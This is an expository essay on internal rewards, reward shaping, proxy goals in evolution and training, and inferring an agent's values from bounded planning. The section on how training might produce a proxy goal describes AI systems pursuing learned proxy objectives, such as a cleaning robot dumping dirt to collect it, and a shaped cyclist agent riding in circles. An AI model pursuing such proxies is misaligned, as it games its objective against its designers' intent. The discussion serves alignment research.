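G(R) is the agent with internal reward R, h is the history of what happens when it acts in environment M, and U is the designer's score for that history. The designer gives this particular agent a reward, sees what it does, and scores the result by a standard the agent may have no access to. If the candidate rewards include the designer's own goal, the best candidate can't do worse than that goal. This guarantee doesn't show how to find the best candidate, and most of these experiments find a good one by trying a great many.

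Sorg's clearest example is a simulated agent on a six-by-six grid with barriers. One corner has an endless supply of worms and another an endless supply of fish. The agent can eat a worm on the spot, or carry it to the fish corner and use it to catch a fish. The designer gets 0.04 points for each worm eaten and 1 point for each fish. The agent starts with no knowledge and learns by trial and error, making a random move one time in ten. It soon learns to eat worms, but fishing is much harder to learn because the agent has to carry the worm to the fish without eating it.

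The internal reward depended only on whether the agent had just eaten a fish, a worm, or neither. Sorg tried many values between −1 and 1 for each case, and repeated the search for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The comparison agents received the designer's own points plus whatever constant worked best, because adding a constant changes how this kind of agent explores at first.

| Lifetime in steps | Best internal reward |
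|---|---|
| Up to 12,000 | Small reward for worms, nothing for fish |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | Large reward for worms, large penalty for fish |
| 26,000 or more | Large reward for fish, large penalty for worms |

The designer values one fish as much as 25 worms, but in the middle row does best with an agent that is penalized for eating fish. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps, which wouldn't leave the agent enough time to make up for the worms it missed. With a longer lifetime, fishing is worth learning, and the penalty for eating worms stops the agent from eating its bait. Agents with the best internal reward switched to fishing at lifetimes of 26,000 steps, but agents with the designer's own points switched only at 40,000. The best internal reward did better than the designer's points at every lifetime, though only slightly at the shorter ones.

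How much a designer gains this way depends on the agent's limitations. In Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, a simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. If the worm is further away than the bird can plan, every action looks equally good and the bird wanders at random. An added reward for doing things it hadn't done recently made it explore systematically. In some cases this helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. The reward made no difference at planning depth 0, where the bird doesn't plan, or at depth 8, where it can always plan a route to the worm.

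In another version, the bird could look as far ahead as it liked, but it couldn't see the worm until it reached it and didn't remember where it had already looked:

| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.09 |
| Rewarded for eating and for novelty | 745 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 1,153 |

The successful internal reward gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating, although the designer cared only about worms. The bird that did worse than chance was planning with a bad model of the world. Planning further ahead couldn't have helped it, because its lookahead was already practically unlimited.

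### Rewards that leave the best plan unchanged

Extra rewards can also go wrong. Sorg describes a simulated cyclist that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to reach a goal. They gave it a small bonus for riding toward the goal but no penalty for riding away from it, and it rode in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as how close it is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent gets an extra reward of:

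F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over a path of T steps, all the potentials in between cancel out, and the extra rewards add up to:

γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

As the path gets longer, discounting shrinks the first part towards zero, as long as the potentials are bounded. The second part depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy and can't change which one is best. Without discounting, a cyclist who rides ten metres towards the goal and ten metres back gains 10 and loses 10, so riding in circles earns nothing overall.

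Ng and his co-authors also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. Other changes may be harmless in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of them.

A potential works much like a belief about which states are valuable. Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several common learning methods, these extra rewards have the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different value estimates. Sorg proved a similar result for planners that look H steps ahead. Such a planner ranks its plans the same way whether it receives potential-based rewards or uses Φ as a heuristic score at the edge of the search tree, because the two totals differ only by the constant Φ(s_0). So although a potential can't change the best policy, it can change what a planner with a limited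 horizon does, as Shannon's chess formula does.

Other internal rewards can favour one of two routes that collect the same points and end in the same state. A heuristic score has to rate those routes equally.

Sorg argues that tuning the reward doesn't help if the planner's only fault is that it stops too soon, since an exact score at the edge of the search would fix that completely. It can help when the planner also makes mistakes inside the search tree, for example because it samples only a few possible futures. Sorg tested this on small mazes with pits that send the agent back to the start. Tuned rewards did better than tuned heuristic scores, and deeper search made the scores less useful.

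In one of the maze tests, a tuned score also did better than the exact continuation value, even though heuristic scores are supposed to estimate that value. The tuned score did better because it offset some of the planner's other faults.

The board game Othello was a harder test. Sorg's program used Monte Carlo tree search with 100 simulated lines of play per move, and played a fixed opponent that searched to the same depth. The rewards and the heuristic scores were both based on which squares each side held. At a depth of 2 turns, the program did no better with tuned rewards than with the scores. At 16 it won more often with tuned rewards than with any of the scores, but at 32 it did no better with them than with the best score. Sorg suspects that the errors at depth 32 were too large for either method to correct. Rewards therefore do have an advantage over scores, but only for an agent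 that makes the right kind and amount of error.

The potentials in Ng's theorem depend only on the state of the world, so the theorem doesn't cover rewards for learning, such as the bird's reward for novelty. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) extended the theorem by letting the potential depend on everything the agent has seen so far. It proved that extra rewards of this form never change which learning method is best on average across a range of tasks, and that no other form guarantees this. For an ordinary agent learning a single task, the paper requires the potential to stay within a limit and never fall during training. Eventually the potential has almost no room left to rise, so pursuing it can hardly affect what the agent ends up doing.

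They tested this on a standard problem in which a weak car has to reach a flag at the top of a hill. The car must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum, and it loses a point for every step it takes.

| Extra reward | What the car learned |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom of the valley | To avoid the flag and keep collecting the extra reward |
| The same distance, used as a potential | Nothing harmful, but no faster than without it |
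| Greatest distance so far, used as a potential | To reach the flag sooner |

Lidayan and her co-authors suggest that the current distance was unhelpful as a potential because the car had to roll back to succeed, and it lost reward whenever it did. The theorem guarantees that the agent's final goal stays intact, but a designer still has to find a potential that speeds up learning.

### Why people want food and status as well as children

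Singh and colleagues also apply the optimal reward problem to evolution. Reproductive success takes the place of the designer's score, and the internal reward is whatever an animal is born enjoying. In one of their simulations, an agent lived for 20,000 steps near two boxes, which contained food only during the second half of its life. Of the 54,000 internal rewards the researchers tried, the best one penalized hunger less just after the agent opened a box, even an empty one. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, which an observer might have called play, and had already learned to open them when the food appeared.

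Evolution selects for descendants, yet people want other things too. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain this by the limits on what people can be born knowing. A small mutation can make someone like carrots a little more, but it can't easily make them understand vitamin A.

Their model is an animal deciding whether to eat some food. It will survive and reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't. It receives a signal about each probability and turns the signals into estimates. Success is worth 1 to the animal and the act of eating is worth y, so it eats if:

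y + (estimate of p) − (estimate of q) > 0

If the animal reads its signals correctly, the best y is zero. It will eat when eating helps, without having to enjoy it. Otherwise, the best y satisfies:

E[ p − q | estimated difference = −y ] = 0

When the animal is exactly undecided, eating and not eating should give it the same real chance of success. The pleasure makes up for the animal's error in close decisions, because a small change in y can affect only those. The pleasure needn't reflect how useful eating is on average.

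The assumption that drives this result is that the animal has to use one rule to turn every signal into an estimate, however reliable the signal is. Suppose q is always one third, but the signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1. The signal about p is exact, and p itself is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The animal takes both signals at face value. Samuelson and Swinkels show that the best y is then one third, and the chances of success follow from their set-up:

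| Animal | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Cares only about success | 50% |
| Also enjoys eating, with y at one third | 52.5% |
| Knows that q is always one third | 55.6% |

So pleasure recovers almost half of what the animal loses through ignorance. An animal that could learn the right rule for each kind of signal would do even better and wouldn't need the pleasure.

People don't treat all evidence alike, and Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but they argue that any set of rules will be crude compared with the variety of situations people face. That is plausible, though it means their result gives a reason to expect some built-in pleasures without predicting which ones. For example, the more people underestimate what status will bring them, the more useful a taste for status would be. But Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people may understand social life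 better than the dangers of hunting, so their model makes a stronger case for enjoying food than for enjoying status.

The model also explains why a desire might depend on the situation. Suppose people can judge well whether a hunting trip is too dangerous, but can't judge whether a famine is coming. If they always want steak badly, they will go on hunts that they rightly think are too risky, but if they never want it much, they will pass up steaks they should have eaten. A craving that appears only when a steak is within reach avoids both problems. This kind of craving also leads people to put the cashews away before dinner, so that they won't be tempted to eat them.

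Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that evolution may have led people to choose as if outcomes will feel better than they do. If so, mistaken forecasts of happiness such as the impact bias could be part of what motivates people, and not just failures of imagination.

People who prefer good food to more children are not necessarily making a mistake. Evolution has no values, even though the model treats reproductive success as if it were a designer's goal. Eating for pleasure may involve no choice loss when measured by the person's own underlying values.

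### Working for points

A proxy can also influence people who know exactly what it is for. *Medium maximization* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2003) studies the effect of a medium, such as points or money, that people receive for their effort and can exchange for what they want. One group of students chose between a six-minute task that earned vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task that earned pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task.

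For another group, the shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one 100. Students could trade 50 to 99 points for the vanilla, or 100 points for the pistachio. The ice cream and the work were the same as before, but now more than half the students chose the longer task. Since most students preferred the vanilla deal when there were no points, some in this group probably worked longer for ice cream they liked less.

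Hsee and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of advantage, because 100 points looks better than 60 even if it buys nothing better. They describe two other illusions, in which points make an uncertain prize seem certain, or make extra work seem as worthwhile as the work before it when each extra point buys less. Spiller and Ariely (2020) discuss a related mistake with money, in which people respond to the numbers on wages and prices even when the wages buy the same amount.

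The students were told exactly what the points would buy, so poor foresight can't explain their choice. But that doesn't prove they wanted points for their own sake. Some may have assumed that the prize with the higher price was better. Others may have considered only the larger number, much as people judging life in California think mainly about the weather. A researcher could test whether the points had become a goal by offering people extra points after telling them that the shop had closed.

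### How training might produce a proxy goal

In the optimal reward problem, someone chooses the agent's internal reward. Developers who train a neural network choose only how to score its behaviour, and the network may end up with goals that nobody chose. Three accounts of how this could happen rest mainly on argument and analogy, so they are more useful for identifying possibilities than for estimating how likely each one is.

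Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), argue that when a trained system itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, training may favour an objective that takes little computation to evaluate over the one the developers had in mind. Someone who cared only about having descendants would have to work out how a stubbed toe affected their chances, whereas someone who dislikes pain knows at once that it was bad. Similarly, a cleaning robot might learn to pursue dust in its vacuum cleaner, which it can measure easily, instead of a clean house. It would do well in training, but it might later discover that emptying a plant pot onto the floor is a quick source of dirt.

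One objection is that a trained system may not have an objective at all. It could do well through a large collection of learned responses, without searching for a way to achieve anything. Another is that a system can keep the right goal and save computation by using a heuristic score to pursue it. The robot's goal could be a clean house, with the dust in its vacuum cleaner as a sign of progress. It would behave identically in training to a robot whose goal is to collect dust, so their scores wouldn't favour either. Hubinger and colleagues could reply that the robot with the dust goal is simpler, because it doesn't need to represent a clean house as well. This matters only if training favours simple systems strongly enough.

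Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, describes people as having many learned influences on their choices, called shards, rather than a single objective. Suppose a baby sees a glass of juice, reaches for it and enjoys the taste. The brain's reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice. After many such experiences, the baby has a shard that becomes active when juice is nearby or comes to mind. As the child learns to plan, the shard starts to favour plans that lead to juice. On this account, reward shapes what people value without becoming the thing they value. Other shards favour seeing friends or avoiding dogs, and what the child does depends on which shards are active and how strong they are. This fits the fact that some people can't resist cashews on the table but never think about the ones in the cupboard.

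Shard theory's main weakness is that it predicts little about which influences will form or how strong they will be. A researcher can propose a shard to explain almost any behavior after seeing it. The cashew example doesn't show that the craving was learned, since it could instead be a situation-dependent craving built in by evolution, as Samuelson and Swinkels suggest. Shard theory also leaves open what happens when an agent thinks about its own values. If one influence makes the agent save money and another makes it spend the savings, the agent has a reason to settle the conflict.

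Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes one way this could happen. An agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Someone who dislikes cheating at cards, breaking promises and lying to friends might decide that honesty is what matters. They would then apply it in situations they had never cared about before, and might give up some old habits, such as praising a bad present. In an AI, many narrow influences from training could merge this way into a few goals that apply everywhere.

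When a simple moral principle leads to a conclusion they find terrible, many people give up the principle. An agent can also settle conflicts between its values without simplifying them, by deciding how much of one it would trade for another. Its choices would then be consistent even if it still valued a hundred different things. The same habits can also fit several broad values. Someone who never lies to friends might conclude that they value honesty, loyalty or being liked, and these lead to very different choices once the friends are gone.

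### When the agent or its surroundings change

A potential-based reward matters less as an agent gains computation. An agent that can find the best policy finds the same one with or without the extra reward, so enough planning removes any harm from a poor potential.

Other proxy goals can become more harmful the longer an agent lives. The agent with a lifetime of 25,000 steps learned to eat worms because its designer rewarded worms and penalised fish. Sorg shows that it earns close to 0.04 points a step once it has found the worms. The agent given the reward for longer lifetimes spends about 12,000 steps learning to fish, but overtakes the worm-eater by step 26,000. To catch up that quickly, it must earn about 0.07 points a step. At those rates, after 50,000 steps the fishing agent would have about 2,700 points and the worm-eater at most 2,000.

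Suppose the worm-eater gains enough computation to work out immediately how to fish. With the designer's goal, it could earn about 3,500 points in 50,000 steps. But it still has the reward that penalises fish, so it will use the extra computation to eat worms more efficiently and earn no more than 2,000. That reward suited the agent when it was slow to learn and had little time, but now it loses the designer about 1,500 points.

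The bird experiment can't show this effect because Sorg and colleagues chose a new internal reward for every planning depth. A designer who does that can reduce the proxy's influence as the agent improves. Evolution changes what people enjoy far more slowly than people change their surroundings, so people can still crave rich food after the risk of famine has passed.

Proxies that an agent learns during its own life may not last as long as built-in ones. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which animals came to like a cue because it came before food, then lost interest when the food stopped coming. Their liking for exploration needed no such support, which is one reason psychologists concluded that it was built in. If learned goals in other agents work the same way, they will fade when they no longer lead to reward, provided the agent keeps learning and still receives the original reward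 signal. A system that stops learning after training won't lose its proxies this way. It can abandon a proxy only if it still values what the proxy was for and can tell that the proxy no longer serves that purpose.

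## Inferring an agent's values from short-sighted choices

Someone watching an agent pursue a proxy can't easily tell whether the agent wants the proxy for its own sake or as a means to something else. A single choice between two plans can be just as ambiguous. For example, an agent chose plan A, which yielded 6 in each of the first two periods and 10 afterwards, over plan B, which would have yielded 3 in each of the first two periods and 24 afterwards.

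An observer who assumes that the agent foresaw all of this can work out how little it must care about the later period. If w is the weight it gives to everything after the second period, it prefers A only when:

12 + 10w > 6 + 24w, which means w < 3/7, or about 0.43

But the agent in the example gave the later period its full weight. It chose A because it scored both futures at 14. An observer who knows those scores learns nothing about w from the choice, since 12 + 14w is larger than 6 + 14w for any w.

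The difference matters if the observer acts for the agent. A financial adviser who assumed the choice reflected the client's values would keep recommending plans like A, and the client would lose 8 each time.

### Working backwards from a limited planner

Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goals by modelling how it plans. The observer lists the possible goals, works out what an agent with each goal would probably do, and compares these predictions with what the agent did.

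Suppose an observer considers two kinds of agent equally likely. One is patient but gives all distant futures the same score. The other foresees everything but halves the value of a payoff for each period of delay. Both would choose plan A, so that choice leaves the odds unchanged. The agent then chooses between 5 now and 8 next period, which both kinds can foresee. The patient agent should take the 8, while the impatient one values it at 4 and should take the 5. If each kind mistakenly picks the option it values less one time in ten, and the agent takes the 8, the probability that it is patient rises to 90%.

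Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, applied this reasoning to whole sequences of actions. Their model of the agent works like this:

1. The agent has one goal from a known list.
2. It draws a random search budget, which limits how many states it can examine.
3. It searches until the budget runs out, using a heuristic score to decide where to look, and picks a promising state it has found.
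4. It carries out the plan for reaching that state, then searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The observer simulates many such agents for each goal and gives more weight to those whose behaviour matches the real agent's. In symbols:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) · Σ P(plans | goal) · P(actions | plans)

The sum covers the partial plans that the agent might have made along the way.

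In one game, an agent wants one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, and uses the key on the first door on the way to the blue gem. It is now stuck, because it needed to collect two other keys first. The model correctly infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, although the agent will never get it.

The standard alternative assumes that the agent knows the best plan but sometimes acts at random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested two versions, one with a limit on computation and one that saw the agents' routes in advance. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first three quarters of the way through.

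| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Random slips | Random slips, routes seen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The version without advance knowledge did no better than guessing in two tasks, because it couldn't finish its calculations. The version that saw the routes in advance did slightly better than the limited planner in the last three tasks and much better in the first, but nobody could use it to follow an agent in real time. So by this stage the main advantage of modelling a limited planner was that it made the calculation feasible. Modelling a limited planner helped more early in the gem game, where it was right 74% of the time after a quarter of the route, compared with 44% without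 it.

The limited-planner model's inferences also resembled those of human observers. Eight people guessed the agent's goal at several points along ten routes, and their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with the limited-planner model and 0.51 with the version that was given the routes. When an agent turned back for a second key, both the people's guesses and the limited-planner model's inferences changed. The other model treated turning back as a possible random mistake.

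These tests were fairly easy, because the observer had a short list of goals and the imperfect routes were generated by the same model the observer used. With routes from five real people, accuracy was still 79% in the gem game and 73% in the word game. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a goal as a small computer program instead of choosing from a short list. The program can include subgoals, their order and limits on how to reach them, and the method infers it by working backwards from a robot planner with limited rationality.

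### Inferring how far the agent looks

An observer usually doesn't know how much an agent has thought. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, inferred this amount together with the agent's goals. Many search procedures build each step on the last one, so an observer who runs the longest search also gets the results of all the shorter ones and can compare each with the agent's choices.

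The first test used simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The observer had to infer both how far ahead the agents looked and how much they valued each exit. It correctly predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a model with random slips. But guessing one of the four directions at random should be right about 25% of the time, so the comparison model was very poor.

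The method recovered the lookahead depths almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came from the values it inferred for the exits. If so, it inferred how far ahead the agents looked more accurately than what they wanted. But the agents chose partly at random, which limits how well any method could have predicted them.

Jacob and colleagues then applied their method to human chess games. The inferred amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as expected if it measures how much players think. The method predicted 44.2% of moves, only slightly more than the best alternative's 43.8%. Because the players were known to want to win, the results show that an observer can estimate how much people think when their goal is known, but not that an observer can infer the goal and the amount of thinking at the same time.

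Some tasks reveal nothing about how far ahead an agent looks. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated people doing the Mouselab-MDP clicking task on trees of different sizes. Planners that looked one, two and three steps ahead behaved identically in trees with two levels, so an observer could only guess and was right a third of the time. With six levels, the observer was right 72% of the time. Likewise, patient and impatient agents can both choose plan A over plan B, so an observer needs to give them a different choice to tell them apart.

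### When the observer knows how the agent plans

Even an observer who knows exactly how an agent discounts the future may not be able to tell what the agent should do. Suppose an agent counts next period's payoffs at half their value and refuses to exercise. Exercise might be worth −4 today and 6 next period, which the agent rates at −4 + 3 = −1. Or it might be worth −1 today and nothing later, which the agent also rates at −1. The agent would refuse equally often in both cases, even if it sometimes acted at random. But if both periods should count in full, it should exercise in the first case, where the total is 2, and not in the second, where the total is −1.

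Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that this problem is very common. Suppose the observer wants to give advice that discounts the next period differently from how the agent does. In nearly every task that eventually ends, whatever the agent's values, some other values would produce the same behaviour but call for different advice. Skalse and Abate also proved that the problem arises in some tasks for agents that ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

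The observer could sometimes solve this by watching the agent in another situation. If somebody offers the agent the health benefit without the exercise, how eagerly it accepts will show whether it values the benefit. But watching more situations helps only if the observer already knows how the agent plans.

### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows what an agent would do in every possible situation but not how it plans. The paper describes the agent by a goal R and a planner p, which turns any goal into behaviour. The observer has to find a pair for which p(R) equals the agent's actual behaviour π.

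Any goal R is provably consistent with the agent's policy π, because the observer can assume a planner that ignores R and always produces π. More observation can't help, because π already includes everything the agent would do. Suppose someone tells the agent what plans A and B are really worth, and it switches from A to B. The agent may have corrected a mistake, but the observer could also conclude that the agent wanted A all along and that hearing large numbers confuses it.

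This also puts no useful limit on the harm an observer could do by acting on the agent's behalf. Whatever the observer does, some goal that fits the agent's behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. These pairs all produce the same behaviour:

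| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| What a sensible observer would say it wants | With the errors a sensible observer would expect |
| The exact opposite | The same way, but it treats its goal as something to avoid |
| Nothing | By following a fixed rule for every situation |
| To do exactly what it does | Perfectly |

The last two explanations are empty, but almost as short as any explanation can be. A program for any goal and planner also gives the agent's behaviour, since running the planner on the goal produces it. A few more instructions turn that behaviour into either empty explanation. The opposite goal takes only a few more instructions than the sensible one, because it reverses two signs.

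Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for programming languages in which those instructions are short. They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to derive the sensible explanation.

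Critics point out that the agent's behaviour is also complicated, so the sensible explanation could be the shortest way to generate that behaviour even if it is long. They add that the same argument would work against physics. Someone could replace the laws of nature with a list of every event, generated from the shortest description of the world's history, and the list would be almost as simple as the laws. Yet few people conclude from this that scientists shouldn't prefer simple theories.

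The critics are right that this part of the argument is unproved. Even if the sensible explanation is the shortest, it may be only slightly shorter than the others. The usual way to favour simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so a ten-bit difference makes one explanation about a thousand times as likely as another. Switching to a different programming language could easily change the difference by ten bits. An observer who only wants to predict the agent can use any of the explanations, but one who wants to help it could do great harm by acting on the opposite of the agent's goal.

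### What the observer can add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They note that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method works because they assume that the agent searches for a way to reach its goal, which rules out agents that want nothing or try to fail.

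A researcher could also learn how people plan by giving them tasks with a known goal. For example, the researcher could pay people to reach a particular exit from a maze, record their mistakes, and assume that they make similar ones when they choose their own destination. That assumption fails if they plan differently when they care more about the result.

The observer could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, the observer could read her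 code to find out whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But the observer would still have to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a human brain don't come with such labels.

Asking Alice is easier, but her answer is also behaviour. The observer has to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants.

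None of this shows that agents lack underlying values. A patient agent that chose plan A by mistake still lost 8, even if nobody could prove the loss from its behaviour.

### Choices that a better planner could improve

Economists face the same problem when they advise governments on pensions or taxes on sugary drinks. To judge whether a policy helps people, they have to decide which choices reflect what people want.

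*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent's choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the agent's aims and a perfect ability to find the best option would choose differently. Not every improvable choice is a mistake. If an agent chooses A when B is better by 8, but finding that out would have taken effort worth 9, the agent was right to settle for A. An adviser who could do the calculation easily could still improve the choice. If the agent chose A because it lacked information that the adviser also lacked, the choice wasn't improvable.

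One study compared three ways of detecting improvable choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, most of which involved risk. It examined two patterns that economists have long argued about. One is refusing small gambles that would pay off on average. The other is the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a certain payment to a larger but only likely one, then switch to the larger one when both become less likely in the same proportion.

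| Method | Warning sign | What it implies about the two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Testing understanding | The person misunderstood the options | Neither pattern looks improvable |
| Asking about confidence | The person isn't sure they chose well | Choices without the patterns look improvable |
| Matching patterns | The same pattern appears in a similar task with a correct answer | Both patterns look improvable |

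So economists who relied on confidence would distrust the people trusted by those who relied on matching. Testing understanding was the most reliable method, but it missed many objectively wrong choices in tasks without risk. It can only detect misunderstandings that the researcher thought to ask about.

The mirror experiments rely on matching patterns between risky and riskless tasks. Bernheim and colleagues found that many people thought the riskless tasks involved risk. When the researchers made the absence of risk clearer, or considered only people who had understood it, both patterns became much weaker in the riskless tasks but remained strong in the risky ones. This supports the critics of Oprea's risk experiment.

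The dispute about confidence is harder to settle. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they had felt unsure, and the reason people rated highest was that they couldn't know what they would get. People can be sure a gamble is the right choice without knowing whether they will win, so this kind of doubt isn't evidence that the choice was wrong.

Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question for those who gave not knowing the payment as their main reason. It asked whether they were unsure about the payment or whether not knowing it made it hard to decide. In 74% of cases, people said it made deciding hard. They also examined 948 choices from an earlier study, each between a gamble and a certain payment. People answered less consistently when the gamble's possible payments varied more, which fits the idea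 that uncertain payments make decisions harder.

The extra question suggested an explanation that people might not have thought of, but their inconsistent answers are independent evidence for it. Most people probably understood that the researchers were asking about their decision. But finding a decision hard doesn't mean choosing badly, since people also hesitate when two options are almost equally good. Enke and Graeber accept that confidence alone can't identify mistakes, and say that some of their earlier work may have been imprecise about this. Their case that hyperbolic discounting is partly a mistake also rested on other evidence, including the mirrors.

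Some of these patterns may reflect imperfect information, including about one's own preferences, rather than mistakes or unusual tastes. Someone who only roughly knows how much they dislike risk may be making the best choice they can, based on an estimate of their underlying values.

Economists can't use any of these methods to show that somebody has the wrong goal. If a person understood their options and chose the best one by their own standard, Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove they should have used a different standard. For example, someone who has come to want a salary for its own sake would pass all these tests.

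### Preferences made up when somebody asks

Paul Slovic and other psychologists have argued that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose. If so, an observer may be trying to recover a ranking that didn't exist before the choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that fits this view. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as wine and chocolate. Schuman and Ludwig found that people described their values differently depending on the order of the questions. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle over risky choices and then argued for one of the answers, some people changed their minds about what was rational.

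If people had stable values and estimated them with random noise, the errors would average out over many questions. When an irrelevant number pushes everybody's answers in the same direction, the shift is harder to dismiss as noise, but it could still be a systematic error in reporting a stable value. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether people are making such an error or lack stable values, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give.

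An unstable preference can still settle some choices. Suppose a person knows all the facts about plans A and B, but the weight they give the later period varies between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on how the question is worded. All of these weights are above 3/7, so B is always better, and choosing A loses between 2.4 and 6.6. If the weight instead varies between 0.3 and 0.6, B may be anything from 1.8 worse to 2.4 better. Unless there is a reason to trust one wording more than another, neither plan is then better by that person's values, and the choice has no definite loss.

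Constructed preferences therefore leave only a partial ranking, which may be enough to compare a good career with a disastrous one but not two good careers. Some philosophers go further and think that people help to determine what they value by making such hard choices. On this view, an observer can't find out beforehand which career a person really prefers, because the person's values don't yet settle it.

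### Valuing things that nobody observes

Even an agent with a complete and stable ranking may care about things it can't observe. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country he rarely hears about. If the pictures don't show the genocide, he will rate that world as highly as a similar one without it, although he would much prefer the world without it.

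His rating depends on what he sees, but he cares about what is actually happening, which he can only infer using his own model of the world. Similarly, someone might pay to have their name engraved on a spacecraft that is about to leave the solar system. If the engraver forgets, the customer won't have got what they wanted, even though nothing that happens to them afterward will reveal it.

This is compatible with the idea of underlying values as long as the agent's concepts match the world. An observer with better information can check whether there is a genocide or an engraving. The idea is harder to apply when an agent's picture of the world is wrong about something it cares about. Suppose someone turns down a job abroad to stay near their grandmother's ghost. An adviser who doesn't believe in ghosts can't rank the two plans by how much company the ghost would have.

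The adviser could plan using the person's own beliefs, but would then repeat all their mistakes, including those about salaries and rents. Using the adviser's beliefs instead requires translating the person's values into terms that don't involve the ghost, and there may be several ways to do that. The person might want to honour their grandmother, stay close to the rest of the family, or feel less alone. They may never have had to separate these wants, because believing in the ghost satisfied all three. A complete account of both plans would also end that belief, so how the person then ranked the plans would depend on which of the three they still cared about.

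## Whether it can be rational to choose by rules of thumb

The person who stayed near a ghost had a mistaken picture of the world, while everyone else plans with an incomplete one, because no plan can mention everything relevant to it. Decision theorists have struggled since the 1950s with whether a choice based on an incomplete picture can still be rational.

### Small worlds

Savage gave the theory its usual form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A decision-maker draws up a table with a row for each act and a column for each state the world might be in. Each cell holds the consequence of that act in that state. The decision-maker gives each consequence a number, called its utility, multiplies it by the probability of the state, and adds up each row. The total is the act's expected utility, and the rational choice is the act with the highest total.

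In one of Savage's examples, Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. How much he will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a holiday somewhere warm, and how much he will miss the money depends on whether he falls ill. Each seemingly certain consequence is therefore a gamble over everything that follows, and its utility is already an estimate, like the heuristic score given to a position where a search stops.

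Only a table that covered a whole life could do without such estimates. *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (Modica, 1991) quotes Savage's description of this ideal, in which "a person has only one decision to make in his whole life", namely how to live. Savage called the full problem the grand world and any simplified version a small world. He hoped that small decisions would reproduce the grand one in miniature. But he was dissatisfied with his own account of when they do, because nobody could check it without taking the grand world "much too seriously". Binmore (2017) notes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside small worlds, though many of his followers do.

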